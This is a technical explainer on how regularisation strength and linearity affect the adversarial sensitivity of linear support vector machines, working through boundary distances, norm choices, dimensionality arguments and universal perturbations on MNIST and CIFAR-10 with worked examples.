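# How Regularisation and Linearity Affect the Adversarial Sensitivity of Linear Support Vector Machines

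## What is a linear SVM, and how is its sensitivity to small input changes measured?

A support vector machine (SVM) is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into two classes. A linear SVM separates the classes with a flat boundary and labels a new input according to which side it falls on. In 1995, Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik published the form now in common use, which allows some mistakes on the training examples. A single number, C, sets how heavily those mistakes count.

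By 2004, researchers were already studying how an attacker might fool simple classifiers, and the subject drew much more attention once it extended to far larger models. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that deep neural networks would change the label of an image after an alteration that people could hardly see. An alteration chosen to change the label is called an adversarial perturbation. Finding the smallest one is hard for a deep network, where researchers mostly rely on estimates, but takes only one division for a linear SVM. The linear SVM is therefore convenient for examining two suspected causes of sensitivity. One is weak regularisation, which is too light a penalty on large weights during training and lets the model fit noise. The other is linearity, which keeps the boundary flat whatever the shape of the data.

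### Images as vectors

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 values. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes at 32 × 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each image is a list of 3,072 values. An image is therefore a point x in a space of 784 or 3,072 dimensions.

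An SVM separates two classes, so experimenters usually pick two classes from a dataset. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, used the 3s and 7s from MNIST. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, used the 4s and 5s from MNIST and the airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10.

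A linear SVM labels an input x by the sign of w·x + b. The vector w holds one weight for each input value, b is a constant, and w·x is the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by its weight. The points where w·x + b is zero form the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in 784. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary and so sets its orientation, while changing b shifts the boundary without rotating it.

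### The soft-margin objective

Training consists of finding the w and b that minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)),

where the sum runs over the training examples and y is the label of each, +1 or −1.

The second term uses the hinge loss, which depends on the product y(w·x + b). This product is positive exactly when the model classifies an example correctly. The loss is zero when the product is at least 1 and increases linearly as the product falls below 1. A correctly classified example close to the boundary therefore has a small loss, while a misclassified one has a loss greater than 1. Tanay and Griffin (2018) point out in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* that penalising correct examples near the boundary enforces a kind of safety margin.

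The first term, half the squared length of w, is the regularisation. An example whose score w·x + b is 1 or −1 lies at a distance 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, by a formula derived below. Smaller weights therefore widen the strip around the boundary in which examples are penalised.

C sets how much the errors count relative to the penalty on the weights. When C is small, errors add little to the objective and the penalty dominates, which is strong regularisation. When C is large, training can produce long weight vectors just to get a few more examples right. *Support Vector Machines*, a chapter in the manual for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, therefore describes C as an inverse regularisation parameter. Other authors put the adjustable weight on the first term and write (λ/2)‖w‖² plus the average hinge loss over n examples. Dividing by λ gives the expression above with C = 1/(λn),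 so a large λ corresponds to a small C.

If a flat boundary separates the training examples perfectly, then as C grows without limit, the penalty eliminates training error and the result is the hard-margin SVM. It uses the shortest w for which every example has y(w·x + b) of at least 1. Because the strip has half-width 1/‖w‖, the shortest w gives the widest empty strip, and the nearest training example is as far from the boundary as it can be.

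LinearSVC, scikit-learn's linear solver, squares the hinge loss and also penalises b, so its boundary can differ from that of the library's general SVM routine at the same C.

### The distance to the boundary

Suppose an attacker adds a change r to an input x. To reach the boundary the change must satisfy w·(x + r) + b = 0, or w·r = −(w·x + b). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·r| is at most ‖w‖ times ‖r‖. So no change shorter than

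|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

can do the job, and a change of exactly that length does it if it points straight along w. This is the adversarial distance of x. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the change itself in closed form, r = −(w·x + b)w/‖w‖², which is the perpendicular dropped from x onto the boundary. Strictly speaking it lands on the boundary and the label flips a hair beyond. Fawzi and colleagues count arrival as a flip; the *DeepFool* method lengthens the whole perturbation by 2 per cent to get across.

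Instead of measuring a change by its Euclidean length, another common choice is to limit how far any single pixel may move, without limiting how many pixels change. Hölder's inequality then replaces Cauchy–Schwarz, so |w·r| is at most the largest single-pixel change times ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights. The distance to the decision boundary becomes |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁. An attacker reaches the boundary with the smallest such change by moving every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight. This is the fast gradient sign method, which *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) describes as the strongest possible attack on a linear model under a per-pixel limit.

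For example, suppose inputs have only two values, with w = (1, 2) and b = 0. The point x = (9, −2) has score 9 − 4 = 5. The length of w is √5, so the distance to the decision boundary is 5/√5, about 2.24. The shortest change that reaches the boundary is (−1, −2), which moves the point to (8, −4), where the score is zero. Under a per-pixel limit, the distance is 5/3, about 1.67, and lowering both values by that amount also brings the score to zero. Moving the point any distance along (2, −1) leaves the score unchanged.

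If we double w and b, so that w = (2, 4), the score doubles to 10 and the length of w doubles to 2√5, so the distance is still 2.24. Multiplying w and b by any positive constant leaves the boundary and all distances to it unchanged. Only the direction of w and the offset b/‖w‖ matter to an attacker. Tanay and Griffin (2018) express this by writing the score as ‖w‖ times the true distance. So small weights alone do not make a model robust, nor does a large jump in the score alone make it fragile. However, the hinge loss does depend on ‖w‖ because its threshold is at a score of 1, so C can influence which direction training selects, as a later section explains.

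The choice of norm is partly a matter of taste. Tanay and Griffin preferred the Euclidean norm in 2016 because a viewer's impression depends on how many pixels change as well as on how much each changes. A per-pixel limit treats a change to one corner pixel the same as an equal change to every pixel. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that no norm suits every task, though they think the per-pixel limit is probably better for nearly black-and-white images like MNIST's. Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel MNIST image by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 under the per-pixel norm, but 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 under the Euclidean norm.

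Both formulas also leave out the minimum and maximum pixel values. If the smallest change that reaches the boundary would push a pixel outside this range, a real attacker must make a larger change.

### From one distance to many

Each input has its own distance, and there are several ways to boil a data set down to one figure. They can disagree badly.

An SVM's margin is the smallest distance from any training example to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues instead use the average distance, ρ_adv, which is the mean length of the smallest label-changing perturbation, and they warn against confusing it with the margin. For example, if one class consists of (1, 2) and (9, −2) and the other of (−1, −2) and (−9, 2), the hard-margin boundary has w in the direction (1, 2), and all four points lie 2.24 from it. A boundary with w = (1, 0) also classifies all four correctly, at distances of 1, 9, 1 and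 9. Its margin is less than half as large, but its average distance, 5, is more than twice as large. A hard-margin SVM selects the first boundary because its margin is larger. Tanay and Griffin observed the same effect on image data, where maximising the minimal separation of two classes left a very small average separation.

In this example, the boundary with w = (1, 0) is that of the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class whose mean is closer. The class means are (5, 0) and (−5, 0), and w points from one to the other. Tanay and Griffin use this classifier as a reference. Their deviation angle is the angle between its weight vector and that of the model under study, expressed as a fraction of a right angle. The hard-margin boundary in the example deviates by 63 degrees, or 0.70 of a right angle.

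On a given data set with two classes of equal size, the deviation angle alone determines the average signed distance of the examples from the boundary. The signed distance is y(w·x + b)/‖w‖, which is negative for examples on the wrong side. Averaging it over both classes cancels the constant b and leaves ½‖j − i‖ cos θ, where i and j are the class means and θ is the deviation angle. Tanay and Griffin derive this in the 2018 paper. If the means are 10 apart and the angle is about 63 degrees, the average is 2.24. The nearest centroid classifier, whose deviation angle is zero, has the largest average any flat boundary can reach. Because b cancels, a boundary with the right direction keeps its high average even if it has moved past both classes and gives every input the same label.

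Averages also depend on how an author treats inputs that the model already misclassifies. An input at a distance of 1 on the wrong side of the decision boundary counts as 1 in the average of Fawzi and colleagues, who ignore true labels. It counts as 0 under the earlier definition by Szegedy and colleagues, since the model errs without any change to the input, and as −1 in the signed average of Tanay and Griffin. The choice hardly matters for an accurate classifier, but it can matter for one with a very strong penalty and many errors.

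Another approach is to push every test image the same distance towards the other class and find the distance at which the model misclassifies a chosen percentage of the test set. In 2016 Tanay and Griffin chose 99 per cent. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose 90 per cent for one of the attacks they compared, because they had found that on some data sets a single-step attack never causes a deep network to misclassify every image, however large the step.

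Recent work mostly reports robust accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the share of inputs for which no change within a budget ε produces a wrong label. For a linear SVM, it is the share of inputs that lie on the correct side of the decision boundary at a distance greater than ε, so it can be computed for every budget from the signed distances, without simulating an attack. The 99 per cent perturbation is the budget at which robust accuracy has fallen to 1 per cent.

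For the four points, which boundary is more robust depends on the budget ε. At ε = 2, the hard-margin boundary has a robust accuracy of 100 per cent and the nearest centroid boundary has 50 per cent. At ε = 3, the hard-margin boundary drops to 0 per cent, while the nearest centroid boundary stays at 50 per cent. Anyone claiming that a setting "improves robustness" therefore needs to say how robustness was measured.

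### Comparing figures from different studies

A distance is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the inputs. MNIST pixels may run from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1, and the same perturbation is 255 times as large on the first scale as on the second. A per-pixel limit of 8/255 assumes the range from 0 to 1 and corresponds to eight steps of an 8-bit image. Fawzi and colleagues rescale each image to a Euclidean length of 1, so a distance of 0.1 is a tenth of the image's length. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues get a comparable figure by dividing the length of each perturbation by the length of its image before averaging.

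The number of pixels also affects the perturbation's measured size. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged their digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200, the 99 per cent perturbation rose from 4.6 to 31, although the perturbations looked no larger. The same visible change has about seven times the Euclidean length when it is spread over about fifty times as many pixels.

To judge whether ρ_adv is small, Fawzi and colleagues compare it with the average distance from a training image to the nearest training image of the opposite class. On their unit-length images, this distance is 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. They treat a perturbation one tenth of this distance as too small to change what the image shows. The factor of ten is a rule of thumb, but the comparison is useful because it measures perturbations against the spacing of the data.

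The effect of C also depends on the scale of the inputs. If every input value becomes 255 times larger, weights 255 times smaller give the same scores, and the penalty ½‖w‖² shrinks by a factor of 255², or 65,025. C must then be divided by 65,025 to give the same boundary. A C of 1 may therefore mean strong regularisation in one paper and almost none in another. The scikit-learn documentation advises scaling the data before training because SVMs are not scale invariant.

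Rescaling pixels by different factors changes which boundaries have a short w. Tanay and Griffin found that after two standard preprocessing steps of this kind, the penalty no longer kept the boundary away from the images in the original pixel space.

### Kernels, and what "linear" can mean

An SVM can also draw a curved boundary by using a kernel, a function K(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs. The score of a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to training examples, Σ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b, where each αᵢ lies between 0 and C and most are often zero. If the kernel is the plain product x·x′, the score simplifies to w·x + b and the SVM is linear. The polynomial kernel (γ x·x′ + r)ᵈ allows polynomial boundaries of degree d. The Gaussian or RBF kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), decreases as the inputs get farther apart. A large γ makes this kernel narrower, so each training example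 affects only nearby inputs and the boundary can bend more sharply.

In effect, a kernel maps the inputs into another space, often of far higher dimension, and the SVM draws a flat boundary there. Fawzi and colleagues stress that the margin of a kernel SVM is a distance in that other space, while an attacker changes pixels. Dividing the score by ‖w‖ therefore no longer gives the distance to the boundary in pixel space, and one has to search for it.

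*DeepFool* is one way to search for a small perturbation that changes the label. At each step, it uses the local slope of the score to approximate the curved boundary with a flat one, then takes the shortest step to that flat boundary. It repeats this until the label changes, but a shorter perturbation may exist. Other attacks have the same limitation, so estimated distances and robust accuracies for curved boundaries tend to overstate the model's robustness. Yadav and colleagues run two gradient-based attacks and report the lower accuracy, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

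The parameter C controls regularisation, but there is no standard parameter for linearity. A linear SVM has a flat boundary at every value of C, so changing C does not make it more or less linear in its inputs. Researchers who want to study linearity have to change the family of models and choose some property of the family as a stand-in. Fawzi and colleagues compare a linear SVM with polynomial kernels of degree 2 and 3 and Gaussian kernels of two widths, and then study neural networks with one, two or three hidden layers. They use the term "flexibility" and acknowledge that it is much harder to quantify for a network than for a polynomial. Yadav and colleagues vary both the width and the smoothness of the kernel.

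These stand-ins have no common unit, so nobody can say whether going from degree 2 to degree 3 is a larger step away from linearity than narrowing a Gaussian kernel. Adding a layer to a network also changes much more than the shape of its boundary. Experimenters don't always hold regularisation constant while they vary flexibility, either. Fawzi and colleagues set the regularisation of their SVMs by cross-validation, which uses accuracy on held-out data and may lead to a different strength for each kernel.

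## Is every linear model with many inputs easy to fool?

The usual reason for expecting linear models to be fragile is that they have many inputs. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and changes too small to notice in any one pixel might add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) developed this idea into an argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and it soon became the standard explanation. Whether the argument holds depends on how the distance between the classes changes as the number of inputs grows, which varies with the kind of data.

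### Many small changes

Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white. A classifier has no good reason to react to changes that small. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore let an attacker change every pixel by up to some small amount ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker uses the fast gradient sign method, in which all the pixels push the score the same way. With n pixels and a mean weight size of m, the score rises by

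ε · m · n.

The limit on the change to each pixel does not depend on n, but the shift in the score grows in proportion to n. If ε is 0.01 and m is 0.1, the shift is 0.78 for a 784-pixel image and 40 for a 40,000-pixel image.

The paper illustrates this with logistic regression, a linear classifier that differs from the SVM mainly in its loss function. A model trained to tell MNIST 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6 per cent of the original images and 99 per cent after a change of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. People can see a change of that size, but they can still read the digits. A linear classifier for all ten digits misclassified 99.9 per cent of images after a change of the same size.

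A linear model with 784 inputs can be fragile, but the experiment kept the number of inputs fixed, so it can't show whether that number was the cause. The paper also makes a weaker and a stronger claim. The weaker claim is that a linear model "can have adversarial examples if its input has sufficient dimensionality", which is hard to dispute. The stronger claim is that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, which implies that every linear model with enough inputs has them.

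### The score grows too

Tanay and Griffin objected that a shift in the score should be compared with the score it has to overcome, which is also a sum over n pixels. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as n grows, the score and the shift both grow in proportion to n, so their ratio stays constant. Suppose each pixel contributes 0.02 to the score on average and the mean weight size is again 0.1. The score is about 16 with 784 pixels and 800 with 40,000, but the attacker needs an ε of 0.2 in both cases.

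This reply holds only if the weights keep matching the images as n grows. If the pixels' contributions had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the score would grow only as √n. The shift in the score from the attack would still grow as n, because the attacker chooses the sign of every change so that none cancel. Goodfellow's argument would then be right, and the ε needed to fool the model would fall as 1/√n.

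The enlarged digits mentioned earlier show which happens with real data. Tanay and Griffin trained one linear SVM on the 28 × 28 images of 3s and 7s and another on the 200 × 200 versions. They filled in the new pixels by linear interpolation and added random noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to every pixel of both sets. Both models had an error rate of 2.7 per cent. Spread evenly over the pixels, the 99 per cent perturbations of 4.6 and 31 come to 0.164 per pixel for the small images and 0.155 for the large ones. The number of inputs rose 51-fold, but the change needed per pixel fell by only 6 per cent. If the scores had grown only as √n, that change would have fallen about sevenfold.

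In 2019, Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity got the same result with logistic regression in *Adversarial Robustness of Linear Models*. They resized the 3s and 7s to four sizes from 10 × 10 to 36 × 36, divided each image's distance to the boundary by √n, and got almost the same figures at every size. They also increased the weight penalty in proportion to n, which is necessary for a fair comparison. If one pixel becomes k identical pixels, weights 1/k as large give the same score, and the sum of the squared weights falls by a factor of k. An unchanged penalty would therefore regularise the models for larger images less.

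Resizing is a rather weak test, however, because interpolated pixels mostly repeat their neighbours, so an enlarged digit varies in about as many ways as the original. The added noise varies independently from pixel to pixel, but its standard deviation in any one direction is only 0.03, which is negligible beside a distance of 31. The two experiments show that a larger pixel count is not harmful in itself, but they don't test what happens when the extra pixels carry new detail, as they do in a photograph.

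### A linear model with 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin also built a problem on which a linear SVM is not vulnerable to adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class classified both the training images and new ones perfectly. Its weights were close to 0 in the left half and close to 1 in the right.

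An attacker who follows these weights from a black image has to lighten the whole right half. At the boundary the right half is mid-grey, and a person would also place the image between the two classes. Lightening it by the same amount again turns the right half white, and the image is then a real member of the other class. The shortest change that reaches the boundary adds 0.5 to each of 5,000 pixels, a Euclidean length of about 35.

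The formula ε·m·n is still correct here. Changing each of 5,000 pixels by 0.5 when every weight is 1 shifts the score by 2,500. But a white image starts 2,500 above zero and a black one 2,500 below, so an attacker needs the full shift to bring either score to zero.

Tanay and Griffin concede that the problem is very artificial. It is a fair counterexample to the strong claim all the same, because the model is linear, the inputs are many and the attack fails. They add that nothing in the linear explanation lets anyone predict which classes of images will be vulnerable. (The boundary can go wrong even here once some of the images are corrupted, as the next section explains.)

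They also doubt whether the altered digits should be called adversarial. The weights of a linear model trained on 3s and 7s look like the average 3 minus the average 7, so an attack along them partly turns one digit into the other. Goodfellow and colleagues, however, had written that the perturbation is not recognisably related to 3s and 7s. The disagreement arises partly because Goodfellow's remark concerns the signs of the weights, which give a pixel with a negligible weight the same prominence as the most important one. The weights themselves look much more like digits.

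### Random noise and random boundaries

If linear models with many inputs are so sensitive, it may seem odd that ordinary noise seldom bothers them. Fawzi and colleagues proved why. They define the noise robustness of a model at an input as the greatest length at which a change in a random direction alters the label with a probability of at most p. For a linear model with d inputs and any p below 1/12, the average noise robustness lies between

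ρ_adv · √d / √(2 ln(2/p)) and ρ_adv · √d / √(1 − 12p),

where ρ_adv is the average adversarial distance.

The proof uses the fact that, in d dimensions, a random change of length η usually moves a point by only about η/√d along any direction fixed in advance. Only movement along w changes a linear model's output. The probability that a random change covers a distance Δ along w is at most 2 exp(−Δ²d/2η²). Setting this bound equal to p and solving for η gives the lower bound.

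For p = 0.01, the noise distance is between 0.31√d and 1.07√d times the adversarial distance. Fawzi and colleagues measured the noise and adversarial distances for linear SVMs on images rescaled to a length of 1. On the MNIST digits, the distances were 0.97 for noise and 0.08 for adversarial changes. Their ratio is about 12, which is within the bounds of 8.6 and 30 for 784 inputs. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the distances were 0.94 and 0.04. Their ratio is about 24, which is within the bounds of 17 and 59 for 3,072 inputs.

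Both measured ratios are close to 0.43√d, the value expected in high dimensions. The component of a random change along w is then very nearly normally distributed, and a normal variable falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean 1 per cent of the time. The ratio should therefore be √d/2.33, or 0.43√d, which gives 12.0 for the digits and 23.8 for the photographs. The measured ratios match these values to within the error introduced by rounding the adversarial distances to two decimal places.

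The theorem concerns a ratio, though, and a large ratio does not make a model easy to fool. The half-black, half-white images have 10,000 pixels, so their ratio is about 43. Noise would need a length of about 1,500 to change the label, which is about 15 times the range from black to white on every pixel. The adversarial change is 43 times shorter, but it still has to turn half the picture grey. The theorem does establish that a linear model's resistance to noise is no evidence of resistance to an attacker.

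Megyeri and colleagues applied the same geometry to a random boundary and a fixed input. They set each of n weights to +1 or −1 with equal probability and asked how far the point (1, 1, …, 1) lies from the boundary through the origin with those weights. The point is √n from the origin, and the best possible boundary is also √n from the point. The expected distance to a random boundary is the average absolute value of the sum of n random ±1 values, divided by √n, which approaches a constant as n grows.

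Their proof mistakenly gives the variance of each weight as 0.25, which is the variance of a variable that is 0 or 1. The weights are −1 or +1, so their variance is 1, and the expected distance tends to √(2/π), about 0.80, instead of half that. The conclusion still holds because both figures are constants. With 784 inputs, a random boundary lies on average about 0.8 from the point (1, 1, …, 1), while the largest possible distance is 28. The expected distance is also at most 1 for any other point of length √n.

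Megyeri and colleagues infer that a boundary far from the data is "very special" and that training may struggle to find it, since training often starts from random weights. This inference is less secure than the proposition, because training an SVM or a logistic regression is a convex problem. It has no false minima, so a solver that runs for long enough reaches the same boundary from any start. The proposition is more useful for describing what goes wrong when a trained weight vector keeps a random component. That component adds to the length of w but contributes little to the score of any particular input, so it brings the boundary closer to nearly all inputs.

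### Attacks that leave the true label alone

A perturbation that makes a 3 look halfway like a 7 is a poor example of a model's error. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) exclude such cases by assuming that the true labels also come from a linear rule, with weights w*. An attack is "consistent" if it changes the model's label without changing the true score w*·x, so the attacker may move only at right angles to w*.

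Let w_⊥ be the part of the model's weight vector w that is perpendicular to w*. With b = 0 and a Euclidean budget ε, a consistent attack on x exists exactly when

ε ‖w_⊥‖ ≥ |w·x|.

For an unrestricted attack, the condition is the same except that ‖w‖ replaces ‖w_⊥‖. A restricted attack can exploit only w_⊥, the part of w that the model got wrong.

If the true label in the earlier example, where w = (1, 2) and x = (9, −2), depends only on the first value, then w* = (1, 0). The score is 5 and w_⊥ = (0, 2) has length 2, so the shortest consistent attack has length 5/2 = 2.5 and moves the point to (9, −4.5). The shortest attack of any kind has length 2.24. If w pointed in the same direction as w*, w_⊥ would be zero and no consistent attack would exist at any budget. This is the case for the half-black, half-white images, where the SVM learned exactly the feature that separates the classes.

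Vilucchio and colleagues then work out how often such attacks exist when the inputs are Gaussian. In the simplest case, each of d input values is independent and has a variance of 1/d. The probability that a consistent attack exists is

2Φ(ε √d sin θ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and θ is the angle between w and w*. Suppose the angle is 60 degrees and the budget is 0.1. The probability is 22 per cent with 10 inputs, 61 per cent with 100 and 98 per cent with 784. It approaches 1 for any fixed budget and any angle other than zero. (The formula counts every change of label, including changes from wrong to right, so the paper also defines error rates that count only the damage.)

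Perfect alignment would prevent this, but a model usually cannot attain it. With a limited number of training examples per input, even the best possible estimator is at some angle to w*, at least when the true weights can take continuous values. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore call consistent attacks an irreducible statistical phenomenon. More data still shrinks the angle, and all their error measures fell as the number of examples per input rose.

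The near-certainty comes from the scaling, however. Each value has a variance of 1/d, so an input's typical length stays at 1 however many values it has. The spread of the data along any single direction, including that of w, is then 1/√d. As d grows, the inputs lie closer to the boundary, and a fixed budget is eventually enough to move nearly all of them across it. Vilucchio and colleagues later analyse trained models with a Euclidean budget that shrinks as 1/√d, because one that shrank more slowly would flip every label. A budget of about 1/√d flips roughly half of them. With 784 values per input, that is under 4 per cent of an input's typical length.

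They also try data whose variance is concentrated in a few directions, with the true weight vector along the direction of greatest variance. Attacks then become less likely for every model they consider. The models that remain most exposed have mistaken weight in directions where the data hardly vary.

Extra input features can even make a classifier harder to fool, if the attacker cannot change them. In a second model, the attacker changes d hidden variables while the classifier sees a larger number of features, some of which are pure noise. Any weight on the noise features spreads out the scores without giving the attacker more influence over them, so fewer data points can be attacked successfully, but the scores also become noisier.

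### How class separation scales

These results look contradictory, but they describe data that behave differently as the number of inputs n grows:

| Setting | Length of a typical input | Distance to the boundary | Distance as a share of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits enlarged by interpolation (Tanay and Griffin) | grows as √n | grows as √n | constant |
| Two Gaussian clouds whose centres differ in every value (Megyeri and colleagues) | grows as √n | grows as √n | constant |
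| Random boundary (Megyeri and colleagues) | grows as √n | constant | falls as 1/√n |
| Gaussian inputs with total variance 1 (Vilucchio and colleagues) | constant | falls as 1/√n | falls as 1/√n |

The Gaussian clouds are an artificial data set that Megyeri and colleagues used alongside the digits. One class centres on (0, 0, …, 0) and the other on (1, 1, …, 1), and every value has a standard deviation of 2. Each added input gives a little more evidence about the class, so the classes become easier to tell apart. With 100 inputs, the best boundary is 5 units from each centre, or 2.5 standard deviations. With 1,296 inputs, it is 18 units away, or 9 standard deviations. In both cases, an attacker has to change each value by about 0.5 to move a typical input across the boundary.

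In the last row of the table, extra inputs do not help in this way. The true score has the same spread however many values contribute to it, so a larger n only makes each value less informative about the class. An attacker who can change all the values by a fixed fraction of their usual size gains from every change. This is the setting where the argument from ε·m·n is correct.

Whether high dimension makes models fragile depends as much on the attacker's budget as on the data. If the budget is a fixed change per pixel, its Euclidean size grows as √n, whereas a fixed Euclidean budget allows less change per pixel as n grows. On the enlarged digits, an attacker with a fixed per-pixel budget does equally well at every size, but one with a fixed Euclidean budget does worse as the images grow.

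Deep networks, unlike linear models, seem to become more vulnerable when images are enlarged. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024), networks that distinguished pictures of dogs from pictures of churches became more vulnerable as the resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 320 × 320. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), adversarial training removed a similar effect on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), it is still an open question whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

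### One perturbation for most inputs

Linear models have one weakness whatever their number of inputs, because adding the same change to any input shifts its score by the same amount. Adding a change r to an input x turns the score w·x + b into w·x + b + w·r, and the extra term w·r doesn't depend on x. If r points against w and is long enough, it pushes every input on the positive side across the boundary. Researchers call such a change a universal perturbation, and an attacker can compute it once and add it to any image.

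With two classes, such a change can fool the model on only one of them, because it pushes the other class further from the boundary. Su, Li and Cui (2022), in *Optimization Models and Interpretations for Three Types of Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that the fooling rate, the share of inputs whose label changes, cannot exceed the share of the larger predicted class. The fooling rates in their experiments reach this limit. A universal perturbation of length 3 changed the labels of 1,135 of the 2,115 MNIST test images of 0s and 1s (53.66 per cent), which is exactly the number of 1s in the test set. A length of 0.5 was enough to change 52.93 per cent of the labels on CIFAR-10 images of dogs and trucks.

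The attacker does not even need the model's own weights. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, consider all the linear classifiers that sort a given training set without error. They prove that a single direction works against every one of them, namely the weight vector v of the hard-margin SVM. This vector is a sum of training examples, Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, in which no αᵢ is negative and the αᵢyᵢ add up to zero. For any other classifier with weights w, it follows that

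w·v = Σ αᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b).

The classifier gets every example right, so every term with a nonzero αᵢ is positive, and w·v is therefore positive too. This means that moving a positive example against v, or a negative example along v, must eventually change its predicted label. For at least one training example, the label changes as soon as the move is longer than the hard margin. The theorem gives no such bound for the other examples, which may have to move a long way.

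A second theorem in the same paper covers models trained on separate samples from the same source. If each model confidently classifies most of its own sample correctly, then with high probability a single perturbation direction fools both models on a large part of both samples. To test this, Charles and colleagues trained 50 linear SVMs, each on 10,000 random MNIST images, and attacked each one with perturbations computed for the others. These perturbations often fooled the SVMs, while random changes of the same size had little effect. The samples partly overlapped because they all came from the same 60,000 images, and this probably helped the attack.

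With ten classes, one perturbation can change far more labels. A multiclass linear SVM has a weight vector for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. A change along one class's weight vector raises that class's score relative to the others by the same amount for every input. It can therefore change the label of any input that the model doesn't already assign to that class. If the ten classes are of similar size, that is about 90 per cent of inputs, and the attacker does best by favouring the class that the model predicts least often. Su and colleagues changed 90.48 per cent of labels on MNIST with a perturbation of length 1, which made the model label the digits as 5s, and 89.60 per cent on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation of length 0.5, which made it label the pictures as automobiles. These figures include inputs that the model had already misclassified.

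Relative to image length, the CIFAR-10 model was more than six times as sensitive as the MNIST model, although the perturbation lengths alone suggest a factor of two. The average image length is 9.30 for MNIST and 29.97 for CIFAR-10, as expected if pixel values run from 0 to 1 in both, so the perturbation is 11 per cent of the length of a typical digit and 1.7 per cent of the length of a typical photograph. Spread evenly over the input values, the perturbation is 0.036 per value for the digits and 0.009 for the photographs, which is about two steps of an 8-bit image.

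Su and colleagues connect the greater sensitivity on CIFAR-10 with its larger number of features, but their figures make it doubtful that this is the full explanation. CIFAR-10 images have 3.9 times as many values as MNIST images. If the adversarial distance fell as 1/√n relative to the length of the input, as in the less favourable rows of the table, this would account for a factor of two. In their two-class experiments, the relative distance differed by a factor of about 50. The average adversarial distance was 1.74 for the MNIST 0s and 1s, or 20 per cent of the length of an image, and 0.13 for the CIFAR-10 dogs and trucks, or 0.4 per cent.

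A comparison within CIFAR-10 supports the same conclusion. The linear SVM that Fawzi and colleagues trained on airplanes and automobiles had an average distance of 4 per cent of an image's length, about ten times that of the model for dogs and trucks, although both had 3,072 inputs. Fawzi and colleagues also used fewer training images, 1,000 against 3,891. A flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 images perfectly in 3,072 dimensions, yet their SVM misclassified 14.5 per cent of its training images. The penalty chosen by cross-validation was evidently strong enough to prevent a perfect fit. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two pairs of classes differ, but it makes the soft-margin penalty a more likely explanation than the number of inputs.

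## Why does the soft-margin penalty change the distance to the boundary?

The soft-margin penalty acts on the length of w, so it can change the distance to the boundary only indirectly. The length of w determines which training examples incur a hinge loss, and those examples determine the direction of w. When C is small, all the examples contribute equally and the boundary is perpendicular to the line between the class means, but when C is large, a few hard-to-classify examples can rotate the boundary until it lies close to nearly all the others.

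### Small C: the nearest centroid direction

A small C keeps w short and the scores small. Suppose that y(w·x + b) is below 1 for every training example, so that all of them lie inside the margin strip. Each example then has a loss of exactly 1 − y(w·x + b). If the two classes are the same size, b cancels from the sum, and the objective for n examples becomes

½‖w‖² − C w·Σ yᵢxᵢ + Cn.

The minimum is at w = C Σ yᵢxᵢ, which is C times the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones. In terms of the class means x̄₊ and x̄₋,

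w = (Cn/2)(x̄₊ − x̄₋).

This is the direction of the nearest centroid classifier. Reducing C further shortens w without rotating it. Tanay and Griffin explained in 2018 that when every example incurs a loss, each loss falls linearly as the example's signed distance grows, so minimising the total loss maximises the average signed distance.

Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, proved that every balanced data set has such a range of C. This range extends to at least 2/(mD²), where m is the number of examples in each class and D is the largest distance between two examples of opposite classes. They also found that if a flat boundary can separate the classes, any C above 2/G² gives the hard-margin SVM, where G is twice the hard margin.

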